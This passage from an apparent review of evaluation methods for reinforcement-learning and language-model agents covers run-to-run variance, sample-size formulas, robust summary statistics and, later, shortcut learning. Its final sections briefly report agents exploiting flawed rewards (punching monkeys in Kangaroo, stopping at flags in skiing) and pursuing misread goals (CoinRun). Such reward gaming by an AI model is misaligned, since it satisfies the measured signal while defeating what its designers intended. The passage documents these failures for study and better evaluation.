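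In the simplified pendulum example, the standard error of the mean is 367/√100, or about 37, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean is roughly 488 to 632. None of the 100 runs scored inside that interval. With 400 runs, the interval would be half as wide, but the next run would still have a 30% chance of failing. A team that plans to train one agent and use it needs to know how much scores vary between runs, while a researcher comparing the average scores of two algorithms needs to know how uncertain those averages are.

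Papers often plot the mean learning curve with a shaded band for the standard error. Readers can easily mistake a thin band for evidence that the runs behaved alike. If the runs' scores cluster around two values, the mean curve may not resemble the curve of any single run.

The *CRAX* benchmark trained eight algorithms 20 times each on eight tasks to measure how uncertainty shrinks with more runs. On average, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. Further runs narrowed it less.

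Part of the early improvement comes from a multiplier in the confidence interval that falls as runs are added. The usual interval extends t × s/√n on each side of the mean, where s is the measured standard deviation, n is the number of runs, and t is the multiplier, which allows for not knowing the true standard deviation. The multiplier is 4.30 for three runs, 2.26 for ten, and close to 1.96 for a thousand. Going from three runs to ten therefore shrinks the half-width from 2.5s to 0.7s. After that, halving it takes nearly four times as many runs.

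CRAX used ten runs, which gave half-widths of about 5% of the mean on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest, where agents occasionally failed to learn anything useful. The 22% uncertainty from five runs is too large to distinguish two algorithms that differ by 10%.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The standard calculation assumes that two algorithms get n runs each and that their scores have the same standard deviation, σ. An average over n runs has variance σ²/n. The difference between the two averages has variance 2σ²/n, so its standard error is σ√(2/n).

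A test at the 5% significance level declares a difference only if the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is Δ, the observed gap will be scattered around Δ. For it to clear the threshold 80% of the time (a *power* of 80%), Δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. So

Δ = (z(α/2) + z(β)) × σ√(2/n)

where z(α/2) is 1.96 and z(β) is 0.84. Solving for n gives the number of runs per algorithm:

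n = 2 × (z(α/2) + z(β))² × σ² / Δ²

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies this formula to language models, with a standard deviation between runs of about 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per algorithm, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs. Verma points out that many published improvements are about 2 points and that almost nobody trains a hundred models to support a claim of that size.

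With three runs per algorithm and the same standard deviation, a true gain of 2 points has only about a 7% chance of coming out as significant. The observed gap has to be at least 8 points to pass the test, so small experiments that find a significant gain tend to exaggerate it.

The σ in the formula has to be the standard deviation *between training runs*. Verma warns against using the variation between successive checkpoints of one run, or the sampling error of the test set, because neither measures how differently another run might turn out.

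Researchers usually have to estimate σ from a small pilot experiment, and the estimate can be far off. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG with five runs each and measured standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. With ten runs each, the figures were 1,086 and 1,454, so the version that had seemed less variable now seemed more variable. In a separate calculation, they showed that a plausible underestimate from a five-run pilot could lead researchers to plan 7 runs when they needed 17. They advise using at least 20 runs in the pilot and then training more agents than the formula requires.

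### What goes wrong when scores have two peaks

Two-peaked scores make the pilot problem much worse. In the simplified pendulum example, σ is about 37 points on a 100-point scale, and the formula gives about 840 runs per algorithm to detect a 5-point gain in the mean. But a pilot of five runs has a 17% chance of containing no failures. The measured σ would then be close to zero, and the formula would give only a couple of runs.

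If researchers know the true σ, the formula can be fairly accurate. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) simulated comparisons between a two-peaked distribution and a single-peaked one. With a gap of half a standard deviation and 50 runs per group, the t-test detected the difference 70% of the time, almost the rate the formula predicts. The Mann–Whitney test, which uses the order of the scores instead of their values, detected it only 6% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. Researchers often choose rank-based tests like this one because they don't assume a bell curve, but here that choice would usually have led them to miss the difference.

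A comparison of means may also miss an improvement in the successful runs. If a new version of the algorithm cuts the failure rate from 30% to 10%, about 59 runs per version are enough to detect the change. If it instead raises the scores of successful runs from 80 points to 85 without changing the failures, the mean rises by only 3.5 points, which is hard to detect because the failures make the scores vary so much. Reporting the failure rate separately from the scores of the successful runs makes both kinds of improvement easier to see.

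### A claim that did not survive five runs

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, found a two-peaked distribution in a language-model agent and withdrew a conclusion because of it. Their agent operates websites by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click or what to type. On a copy of a job-search site, it never clicked the filter for remote jobs because it wrongly treated the filter as already on. The researchers tried to correct this by training it with a mix of reinforcement learning and imitation of a stronger model's corrections.

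In an earlier draft, the researchers reported 0 successes out of 14 and concluded that changing the agent's weights could not fix this kind of error. They then ran the same update with five seeds and tested each agent on fresh screenshots where the correct action was to click the filter. The success rates were 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76, compared with 0.05 before training, so the original zero had come from the low end of a very wide distribution.

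They also withdrew a claim about the amount of training data. With one run at each data size, the success rate had risen steadily from 0.47 to 0.82 as the number of examples grew from 4 to 16. When they repeated the experiment with three different draws of the data, the average success rate fell and then rose again.

To find the source of the variation, they then trained with eight seeds on each of three independently collected batches of data. On the job-search task, the choice of batch accounted for 48% of the variance. The seed accounted for 10% or less, and much of the rest was explained by neither. Training the same configuration twice gave 0.05 the first time and 0.86 the second.

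Changing only the seed would therefore have hidden most of the problem. When the researchers drew all their datasets from a single batch, the standard deviation fell from 0.36 to 0.18 and the catastrophic failures disappeared. Repeated runs should vary everything that would vary if another team repeated the work, including data collection.

Ten runs on this task suggested one peak near 0.09 and another near 0.80. The evidence for two peaks is not conclusive (p = 0.07), but with only five runs the same test found almost no sign of them (p = 0.38). The researchers calculated that five runs or fewer were enough to show that training helped at all. They would need about 46 runs per task to distinguish two of their tasks whose success rates differed by about 0.18.

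They also estimated how this much variation would affect a typical published result. With a standard deviation of 0.3, a true improvement of 7.7 percentage points would appear as a decline in 33% to 44% of comparisons between single runs. This estimate combines an effect size from other work with the spread in their own experiment, so it doesn't show that any particular published result is wrong. The detailed measurements also come from only one agent, and a second, smaller agent learned the same click much more reliably.

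### Why more test episodes can't replace more training runs

When Sahu and Pandey tested the same trained agent again, they got the same score. The variance between episodes of the same policy (B in the earlier formula) was therefore practically zero, so only more training runs could make the average more certain.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) makes the same point about fine-tuned language models. The study repeated a training recipe with different seeds while keeping the data, settings and benchmark fixed. It describes the resulting spread as what "doing nothing at all" produces, and therefore uses it as the yardstick for any supposed improvement. It found that the variance from training was roughly twice the variance from sampling test questions. At that ratio, an infinitely long test would remove only a third of the total variance and shorten the error bar by about 18%.

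A large test can even make a misleading result look more convincing. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how strongly a model's actions depended on its reasoning, using a score that could be positive or negative. Three runs trained with a reward for accuracy gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. The effect was statistically significant within each run, but its direction differed between runs, so each result was evidence about one policy rather than the training method.

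### When a few runs are enough

Dozens of runs aren't needed when an effect is large and results vary little between runs. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained language-model agents to carry out machine-learning tasks, using two methods and three seeds each. One method, SPICE, succeeded on 69.2%, 68.0% and 68.8% of the tasks, while reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final outcome succeeded on 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%. The gap of about 21 points is roughly twenty times the standard deviation, so three runs per method are convincing. However, all the runs started from the same partly trained model, so they don't measure how much the earlier training might vary.

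*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) also found small differences between training runs when it trained models to write code. The standard deviation over three seeds was about 0.5 percentage points or less for a model with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 for one with 7 billion. But the spread reached 3.3 points in the paper's breakdown of why programs failed, so how much a method varies between runs can depend on what is measured.

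A standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate. Even if the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to more than six times it. The gap in MLToolBench is large enough to remain convincing despite such an error, but a gap of 2 points would not be.

This table applies the sample-size formula to three standard deviations similar to those in the studies above. The formula is unreliable for very small samples, so the table doesn't give exact values below five.

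| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per algorithm for a 20-point gain | For a 5-point gain | For a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | fewer than 5 | fewer than 5 | fewer than 5 |
| 5 points | fewer than 5 | 16 | 99 |
| 30 points | 36 | about 570 | about 3,500 |

### Weighing more runs against their cost

The right number of runs depends on the experiment, and most teams can't manage the larger numbers in the table. The full CRAX evaluation took two weeks on one graphics processor, and its researchers estimate that the same work would have taken close to a year on an older, slower benchmark. For a large language model, even one run can be expensive. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that this limits their percentile method, but they recommend plotting every run even when there are only five.

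Reducing the variation between runs can take less compute than adding more runs. Verma reports that a setup that stored the model's weights in a compressed 4-bit format had about a third of the standard deviation of the uncompressed version. Because the formula squares σ, the number of runs needed for the same claim fell from 56 to about 7.

Another way to save runs is to give both algorithms the same seeds and compare their scores pair by pair, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) proposes for simulations with learning agents. If the paired scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference falls from 2σ²/n to 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, so a correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of runs needed. But pairing helps only if the shared seed makes the two scores rise and fall together. In Sahu and Pandey's experiment, where the seed explained so little, pairing by seed would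 have saved almost no runs. Training both methods on the same batches of data might have saved many more.

Extra runs also can't correct an unfair comparison. On one CRAX task, changing a single PPO setting raised the rewards of three algorithms from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of the previous leader. A hundred runs with the original settings would have measured the lower rewards more precisely but still produced the wrong ranking. Some of the budget for repeated runs may be better used to tune all the algorithms equally well.

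Teams with a fixed budget can rearrange the formula to calculate the smallest gain they have an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 × σ√(2/n). With a standard deviation of 5 points, that is about 11 points for three runs per algorithm, 6 points for ten and 4 points for twenty-five. The figure for three runs is optimistic because the formula assumes σ is known. If a team with three runs per algorithm observes a gain of 2 points, it can report the individual scores and leave open which algorithm is better.

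## Which summary statistics resist outliers, and what do they hide?

Listing every score works for three runs on one task, but a benchmark of 26 games with ten runs each gives 260 scores per algorithm. Readers then need a summary, and the choice of summary can change which algorithm looks better.

Take eight invented scores, on a scale where random play counts as 0 and a human tester's score as 1:

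0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 9.2

The *mean* is 12/8 = 1.5, which suggests better-than-human play even though seven of the eight scores are below 1. The *median*, halfway between the two middle scores, is 0.45. The *interquartile mean* (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Here it is (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6)/4 = 0.45, the same as the median.

If the two lowest scores fall to zero, the IQM is still 0.45, because it discards those two scores whatever their values. It would also stay at 0.45 if the 9.2 were 9,200. If the 0.3 also falls to zero, the IQM falls to 0.375, but the median doesn't change.

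With several tasks, the order of the steps also matters. Researchers traditionally average the runs on each task first, then take the mean or median of those averages. The IQM usually pools the runs from all tasks before dropping any, so it may keep some runs of a task and drop others.

### The Atari 100k case study

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues popularized the IQM in reinforcement learning with *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They studied Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that limits an agent to 100,000 steps of training per game, or two to three hours of play. Papers on it mostly used three or five runs and reported the median over games, because one game could dominate the mean.

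The researchers trained five algorithms 100 times on every game and scored each run by its average return over 100 evaluation episodes. They then repeatedly drew small sets from the 100 runs to see what a team with fewer runs might have reported. The medians varied so much that published rankings were unreliable. An algorithm called DER, for example, probably beats one called OTR, although the published medians had suggested the opposite. (Changed evaluation protocols had distorted some comparisons further.)

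Medians from a few runs are also biased, meaning they are wrong even on average. Suppose two games always give 0.2 and 0.3, and a third gives 0 or 1 with equal chance. The true averages are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the true median is 0.3. But one run of each game gives a median of 0.2 half the time and 0.3 the other half, or 0.25 on average. In the case study, the expected median of an algorithm called SPR differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, which is more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over one rival. Between 3 runs and 100, SPR's expected median shifted by 0.05, while its expected IQM shifted by only 0.006.

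Agarwal and colleagues put the number of runs needed for medians at 50 to 100, more than the 20 or 30 commonly thought to be enough. They also compared SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Detecting a 25% gain took 25 runs with the median, and detecting a 10% gain took 100. The interquartile mean (IQM) needed far fewer. The median depends on the size of only the middle one or two task averages, whereas the IQM averages the middle half of all the scores.

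### Stratified bootstrap intervals

An IQM from a few runs is still uncertain, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting it with a *stratified bootstrap confidence interval*. For ten runs on each of 26 games, the calculation goes like this:

1. For each game separately, draw ten scores at random from its ten runs, putting each score back before the next draw. Some runs will appear twice or more and others not at all.
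2. Compute the IQM of the resulting 260 scores.
3. Repeat both steps many times, for example 50,000.
4. Sort the 50,000 IQMs and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

The resampling is "stratified" because it draws separately for each game, which gives every game the same weight in every resample. The same method works for a mean, a median or any other summary statistic.

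The bootstrap assumes that the observed runs resemble those that other seeds would have produced. This is a strong assumption with only three runs per game. If none of the three failed, no resample can contain a failure. Three scores also tend to lie closer to their own average than to the true one, and the basic bootstrap doesn't correct for this. For a mean, this alone makes the interval about 18% too narrow. Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) nevertheless resampled three runs per Atari game 50,000 times. The repetitions make the calculation more exact but add no information about how other seeds would perform.

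*Position* found the bootstrap much less reliable. On simple classic tasks with equal weights, bootstrap intervals for the mean needed somewhere between 50 and 100 seeds per task to become trustworthy. *Position* applied a stricter standard, requiring the intervals of all eight algorithms to be right at the same time, while Agarwal and colleagues checked the interval of one algorithm. The figure of ten runs is therefore not a reliable guide for ranking many algorithms.

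The interval also treats the games as fixed, so it accounts for the variation from rerunning with new seeds but not from choosing new games. When Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games, the intervals on the full Atari benchmark became much wider.

### Profiles, probabilities and gaps

A *performance profile* shows all the scores at once. For each threshold τ, it plots the share of runs that score above τ:

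F(τ) = (1/(M × N)) × Σ 1[x > τ]

M is the number of tasks, N is the number of runs per task, and 1[x > τ] is 1 if the score x is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. For the eight scores at the start, the curve is at 100% for τ = 0, 50% for τ = 0.45 and 12.5% for τ = 1. If the two lowest scores fall to zero, the curve starts at 75%, which shows the failures that the IQM leaves out. The 9.2 has a limited effect because a single run moves the curve by at most 1/(M × N) at any threshold.

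An algorithm whose curve is above another's everywhere is better at every level of performance, but on large benchmarks the curves usually cross. On the full Atari benchmark, for instance, the algorithm IQN had more runs than Rainbow above thresholds of about twice the human score but fewer above lower thresholds, so either could rank first depending on the summary statistic.

The *probability of improvement* estimates how often a run of algorithm X would beat a run of algorithm Y on a randomly chosen task. For each task, compare every run of X with every run of Y:

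P(X > Y on one task) = (wins + ½ × ties) / (number of pairs)

The probability of improvement is the share of run pairs in which algorithm X outscores algorithm Y on the same task, averaged over tasks. If X scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 on a task and Y scores 0.4, 0.55 and 0.7, X wins 6 of the 9 pairs, or 67%. Agarwal and colleagues applied this measure to published claims on Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. For several claimed improvements, the new algorithm had only a 50% to 70% chance of outscoring the one it was compared with, and for one the chance was 40% to 50%. The measure doesn't reflect the size of a win, so if every run of X beats every run of Y, the result is 100% whether X scores 1% higher or twice as high.

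The *optimality gap* measures how far the scores fall short of a target γ, which is often 1, the human level:

optimality gap = (1/(M × N)) × Σ max(γ − x, 0)

The eight scores fall short of the target of 1 by 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0, so the gap, which is the average shortfall, is 0.525. A lower gap is better. A score of 9.2 counts the same as a score of 1, but every failure counts, so the gap rises to 0.5625 if the two lowest scores fall to zero. The gap needs a sensible target, because if no score can exceed the target, as on some robot-control benchmarks with a maximum score of 1, it equals 1 minus the mean and adds no information beyond the mean.

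### How widely researchers use these tools

Agarwal and colleagues released their tools as a free software library, rliable, and five years later the IQM is common. Tanaka and Mahmood call its bootstrap interval one of the most popular measures of uncertainty in the field. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests agents on modified Atari games, uses the IQM and this interval because a few unusually high-scoring runs often skew Atari results. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the IQM and profiles, although its sample code computes an ordinary mean and standard error.

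Reporting an IQM instead of a mean requires no extra training, whereas going from three runs to ten more than triples the training compute. A paper that reports an IQM may therefore still have used too few runs. According to *Position*, few researchers had adopted the more rigorous and compute-intensive practices by 2024.

Robust statistics also don't correct a biased choice of tasks. Omi and colleagues searched random subsets of their datasets for ones that favoured particular algorithms. For each of three algorithms, they found a subset of 10 to 12 datasets on which it ranked first under both the IQM and the optimality gap. Tuning also reversed the order of two algorithms under both measures when they were compared on 49 datasets.

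### How normalisation can create outlier tasks

Some outliers come from the way researchers rescale scores. The usual formula is

normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

If the human tester barely beat random play, the denominator of the normalised score is very small, and a modest gain looks huge. Suppose random play earns 10 points in each of two games and an agent earns 110 in each. If the human scored 12 in one game and 1,010 in the other, the agent's normalised scores are 50 and 0.1.

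Two of the algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues re-examined scored above 50 on the game James Bond, on a scale where random play is 0 and human level is 1. One score of 50 adds about 0.9 to the mean over 55 games. Averaging only the middle half of the scores excludes such an outlier, but the random and human reference values still influence which scores fall in that half.

Dividing by another algorithm's scores can make the ranking depend arbitrarily on which algorithm is the divisor. Suppose A scores 4 and 1 on two tasks and B scores 1 and 4. Dividing by B's scores gives A 4 and 0.25, a mean of 2.125, so A looks more than twice as good as B. Dividing by A's scores instead reverses the result. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, call this a critical flaw of performance ratios. A geometric mean would correctly show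 a tie here, but it would still treat equal ratios as equally hard to achieve.

Another option is to rescale each game's scores so that the worst algorithm in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. This rules out extreme values but gives no standard outside the comparison. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) points out that the best agent on the game Venture got a perfect 1 by this method, although no agent came close to a human's score.

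Jordan and colleagues instead propose *performance percentiles*, which normalise an agent's score as the share of a reference algorithm's runs that it matches or beats. A run that matches or beats 90% of the reference runs gets 0.9, whether it leads by one point or a thousand, so no task can produce a score above 1.

The method still needs reference algorithms and task weights. Jordan and colleagues set both through an imaginary game between two players. One picks an algorithm and tries to maximise its score, while the other picks a task and a reference algorithm and tries to minimise that score. The second player's best mixed strategy supplies the weights, which prevents an algorithm from winning just because the benchmark contains many variants of a task it does well on.

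These percentiles ignore how far one algorithm outscores another, and adding or removing an algorithm can change all the others' scores. They also need many runs. Jordan and colleagues ran 11 algorithms 10,000 times on each of 15 simple tasks, and their most conservative intervals could separate only the top two from the other nine. They advise 1,000 to 10,000 runs, which is feasible for small simulations but not for most large networks. They also drew the algorithms' settings at random in each run, so their ranking describes untuned algorithms. PPO ranked last, but the intervals couldn't separate it from the other eight algorithms below the top two.

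### When the dropped runs are the ones that matter

The main objection to the IQM comes from Patterson and colleagues, who argue that trimming can remove an algorithm's worst failures and so ignore its shortcomings. They observed rare catastrophic runs of DQN on nearly every task they tried. In a lunar-landing simulation, some agents flew off into space. In a task with a cliff, a few learned to jump over the edge immediately in every episode. An IQM would drop such agents as long as they made up less than a quarter of the runs.

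The interquartile mean (IQM) can hide both occasional failures and rare successes. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses a language model to evolve reinforcement learning algorithms, and tests one on MountainCar, a task in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. The algorithm succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, with scores near −130, and failed in the other two with exactly −200, for a mean of −144.9. An IQM would drop the two failures and the two best runs and come out near −130, as if the algorithm always worked. An algorithm that solved the task in only 2 of 10 runs would have an IQM of −200, the same as one that never solved it.

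Trimming changed a ranking in *SUN* (2026), which introduces a method for exploring unfamiliar environments and compares several variants and rivals. One variant came second by IQM but fifth by median on one of the paper's two measures, because it collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes. The IQM dropped those seeds. The median is normally more robust, but here it was calculated from task averages, and the collapsed runs had lowered the averages for their mazes. The paper counts the trimming as a strength of the IQM because it shows typical performance, but knowing about the collapses is more useful to someone who plans to train one agent for a hard maze.

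Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the IQM together with profiles and intervals, because they say no single metric is enough. They also suggest reporting the mean of the lowest quarter of runs. For the eight scores at the start, that mean falls from 0.15 to 0 when the two lowest scores fall to 0. Patterson and colleagues accept the IQM for large collections of tasks. In Atari, for example, Pong is nearly trivial and Montezuma's Revenge is nearly impossible, so trimming mostly removes games that would distort a comparison.

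This defence is sound, but it depends on the profile. A confidence interval around the IQM doesn't bring back the dropped failures, because it describes the uncertainty of the trimmed average. The profile also hides which tasks the failures came from, because it pools the tasks. Suppose an algorithm has ten runs on each of ten tasks, and 10% of all runs score zero. The zeros may all come from one task that the algorithm fails every time, or from one run on each task, which would make it unreliable everywhere. Both cases can produce the same curve, but a count of failures for each task would tell them apart.

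*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) described each agent by 51 numbers, its normalised scores at every percentile from the hardest game up to the median. One agent counted as better than another only if it scored at least as high at all of these percentiles and higher at one or more. Under this rule, high scores on easy games can't make up for a collapse on hard ones, but in many pairs of agents, neither will count as better.

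### Describing the next run

None of these averages shows how the next training run is likely to turn out. Tanaka and Mahmood's percentile range covers the middle 90% of the observed runs. A *tolerance interval* covers, with a stated confidence (usually 95%), at least a chosen share of all the runs the algorithm could produce.

The difference is large when there are few runs. Suppose a team reports the range from its worst run to its best. Without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, the confidence that this range covers at least a share β of all possible runs is

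1 − n × β^(n−1) + (n − 1) × β^n

where n is the number of runs. For β = 0.9, the confidence is 8% with five runs and 26% with ten. It reaches 95% only with 46 runs. Below that number, the observed scores alone can't supply a 95% tolerance interval for 90% of runs, however the team calculates it. A percentile range from ten runs is always available and easy to read, but it describes those ten runs and may well leave out much of what the algorithm can do.

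Neither range shows how the scores are distributed between its ends. When Patterson and colleagues trained DQN 1,000 times on their version of MountainCar, most agents finished near −450 and a smaller group near −250. A range from −450 to −250 would not show that there were two groups.

### Matching the statistic to the question

The mean is still the right choice when the total reward matters, as it would for a company that earns income from many copies of an agent. For tasks where safety matters, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises adding worst-case and tail measures such as CVaR, the mean of the worst fraction of outcomes.

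| Question | Suitable statistic | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| How much reward will many runs or episodes bring in total? | Mean with a confidence interval | Whether a few outliers produced most of it |
| Which algorithm usually does better across many tasks? | IQM with a stratified bootstrap interval | How bad the worst quarter is and how good the best quarter is |
| At which levels of performance do two algorithms differ? | Performance profile | Which tasks the low scores came from |
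| How often would a run of X beat a run of Y? | Probability of improvement | The size of the wins and losses |
| How far do the scores fall short of a target? | Optimality gap | Any gain above the target |
| How bad are the failures? | Failure count per task, and the mean of the worst fraction of runs | Failures too rare to appear in the sample |
| What range of scores could the next run have? | Tolerance interval, or a percentile range if there are many runs | Separate peaks inside the range |

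## What does it mean for an agent to have learned a task's concept?

A Pong agent that tracks the ball and one that tracks its opponent can have the same mean score, IQM and tolerance interval. Telling them apart requires a test, and the tester has to decide beforehand what would count as having learned to track the ball.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst faced a similar problem in Berlin in 1907. A horse named Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof the right number of times. Pfungst had people ask questions they didn't know the answers to, and in other trials blocked the horse's view of the questioner. Hans mostly failed in both cases. Questioners who knew the answer unknowingly made tiny movements when the taps reached the right number, and the horse stopped tapping when it saw these movements.

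*Shortcut learning* is the equivalent in a trained agent. Training produces a policy that relies on a shortcut cue instead of the task concept, so the agent does well when the two occur together and fails when they don't.

### Three standards

An agent meets the *behaviour* standard for having learned to follow the ball if its actions change when the ball's path changes and stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the background colour. Anyone who can run the agent in a modified game can test this. Passing is good evidence that the agent can handle the modifications tried and weaker evidence that it can handle similar ones, but it doesn't show how the agent follows the ball. A failure can be ambiguous because the modified picture may look unlike anything the agent saw in training.

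An agent meets the *representation* standard if someone could calculate the ball's position from its network's internal activity during play. The network then encodes the position, but the policy may never use it.

The *causation* standard also requires the encoding to drive the agent's actions. A tester changes the encoded ball position without changing the picture, then checks whether the agent moves its paddle as if the ball were in the new position. A pass supports the claim that the agent acts on the ball's position, but only for the situations and edits tried. An edit may also put the network into a state that no real picture would produce. An agent that passes can still play badly or rely on the opponent's paddle as well.

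### The Pong shortcut

In Pong, the agent moves the right-hand paddle and a simple program moves the left-hand one. The first side to reach 21 points wins, so returns range from −21 to 21. The task concept is the position of the ball relative to the agent's paddle.

In Pong, the opponent's program moves its paddle toward the ball's height. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996. An agent can therefore play well by lining up with the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

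The researchers discovered the shortcut with agents that are easy to inspect. These agents receive a list of the objects on the screen, calculate relations such as the distances between them, and choose an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no comparisons. In the Pong example they examined, the tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball, possibly because the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle a more reliable signal.

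Most deep networks can't be read like this, so researchers often use saliency maps (also called importance maps), which mark the parts of the picture that most affect the agent's choice. Maps for deep agents trained with PPO and DQN highlighted the ball and both paddles, as you would expect from proper play. But a saliency map doesn't show what the agent uses each object for. An agent that used the ball only to tell whether a shot was coming, and judged the shot's height from the opponent's paddle, could produce much the same map.

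Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the deep agents and the decision-tree agents, which averaged returns of about 16 and 17 in the ordinary game, fell to the level of random play.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* repeated the test with more algorithms and a different change to the game. Whenever the ball was heading for the agent, the researchers froze the opponent's paddle by overwriting its position in the game's memory. All objects stayed visible, and human players did better on this version than on the ordinary game. The table gives each algorithm's IQM over 30 episodes.

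| Algorithm | Ordinary opponent | Frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |

Five of the six agents fail the behaviour standard. IMPALA kept most of its score, although the 95% interval around the figure of 6 extends from 1 to 10. Training on Pong therefore doesn't inevitably make an agent rely on the opponent.

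The drops show that the other agents depended on the opponent's paddle, but they don't show that those agents ignored the ball. An agent that aimed halfway between the ball's height and the opponent's would do well in the ordinary game, where the two heights nearly coincide, but would miss when the opponent froze. *JAXtari* (2026), a set of modifiable Atari games, offers a randomly moving opponent as well as a frozen one. The random opponent would allow a finer test, in which the tester could record the heights of the ball and both paddles and calculate how closely the agent's paddle follows each of the other two.

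These experiments don't establish whether the representation standard is met, and ordinary game frames can't be used to find out. The height of the opponent's paddle has a correlation of 0.996 with the height of the ball, so it accounts for about 99% of the variance in the ball's height (0.996²). A network that encoded only the paddle would therefore seem to encode the ball almost perfectly. The test needs frames in which the paddle's height does not follow the ball's.

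The causation standard can be checked directly in the decision tree, because the tree is the policy and its comparisons determine the agent's actions. For the deep networks, the researchers changed the game rather than the internal encoding. Their results show that the opponent affects the agent's actions, but they don't show which internal encoding carries the effect.

Delfosse and colleagues also trained new decision-tree agents without the opponent in their list of objects. These agents played both the ordinary game and the invisible-opponent version well, averaging a return of 17.5 in the ordinary game. Information about the ball was therefore enough to play well, but the original agents had learned something else.

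### Shortcuts that don't lower the score

The Pong shortcut at least causes failures once someone changes the game. *Spurious Tool Use* describes shortcuts that can persist while the agent keeps giving correct answers. For a language-model agent that chooses tools, it defines a shortcut by two conditions:

π(tool | question, cue) ≫ π(tool | question)

P(success | question, tool) ≤ P(success | question, no such tool)

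In words, the cue makes the agent much more likely to pick the tool, and the tool doesn't improve its chance of success.

In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on 500 factual questions, each with a tag that looked like a web-index label, and 500 mathematics questions without the tag. They then gave it school-level mathematics problems with and without the tag. The agent searched the web on 40.1% of the tagged problems and 0.9% of the untagged ones. Its accuracy was nearly the same, at 83.0% and 84.4%, so an evaluation that only checked answers would have missed the effect of the tag on searching.

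The shortcut appeared only for the tool that the agent had learned to use well. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on mathematics barely changed. Adding code-like tags to the mathematics questions produced no comparable habit of running code unnecessarily. The evidence comes from two tools in an artificial setup, but it suggests that an agent can become more skilful and more dependent on a shortcut at the same time.

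### Failures that resemble shortcuts

Other failures can produce a high score too, and each calls for a different test.

| Failure | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | A Pong agent lines up with the opponent's paddle | Separate the cue from the task concept |
| Memorised action sequence | An agent repeats the same button presses whatever is on the screen | Add randomness or change the starting state |
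| Misread goal | An agent runs to the end of the level, where the coin always was in training | Move the coin |
| Exploited flaw in the reward | An agent punches monkeys for points instead of rescuing its joey | Check whether it does what the designers wanted |

A memorised sequence of actions works only if the game unfolds the same way every time. In current Atari evaluations, there is commonly a 25% chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so a fixed sequence soon no longer fits what is happening in the game.

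The coin example comes from CoinRun, a platform game. When researchers moved the coin, trained agents avoided it and went to the end of the level. They could still play skilfully, but they were pursuing the wrong goal. A misread goal can also be a shortcut, since the end of the level is a cue correlated with the coin. The Pong agent is different because it tries to return the ball but uses the wrong cue to find it.

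An agent trained with a flawed reward may have learned exactly what is rewarded rather than the intended task. In the game Kangaroo, punching monkeys scores more points than climbing up to the captured joey, so an agent that never climbs can still have a high return. Testing it on more levels with the same reward won't reveal the problem. Delfosse and colleagues created a similar flaw in a skiing game when they added a reward for being close to the flags. They wanted the agent to ski between the flags, but it learned to stop there. They fixed this by also rewarding speed.

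### When behaviour proves that an agent has a model

Two theorems give conditions for inferring from behaviour alone that an agent has learned how its environment works. Both require a limit on the agent's *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best possible policy.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that copes with changes to its environment. Their premises are:

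1. The environment consists of variables that cause one another with certain probabilities.
2. The agent's decision affects its payoff but doesn't change the variables that the payoff depends on.
3. The best policy depends on the environment's probabilities, so some changes call for different decisions.
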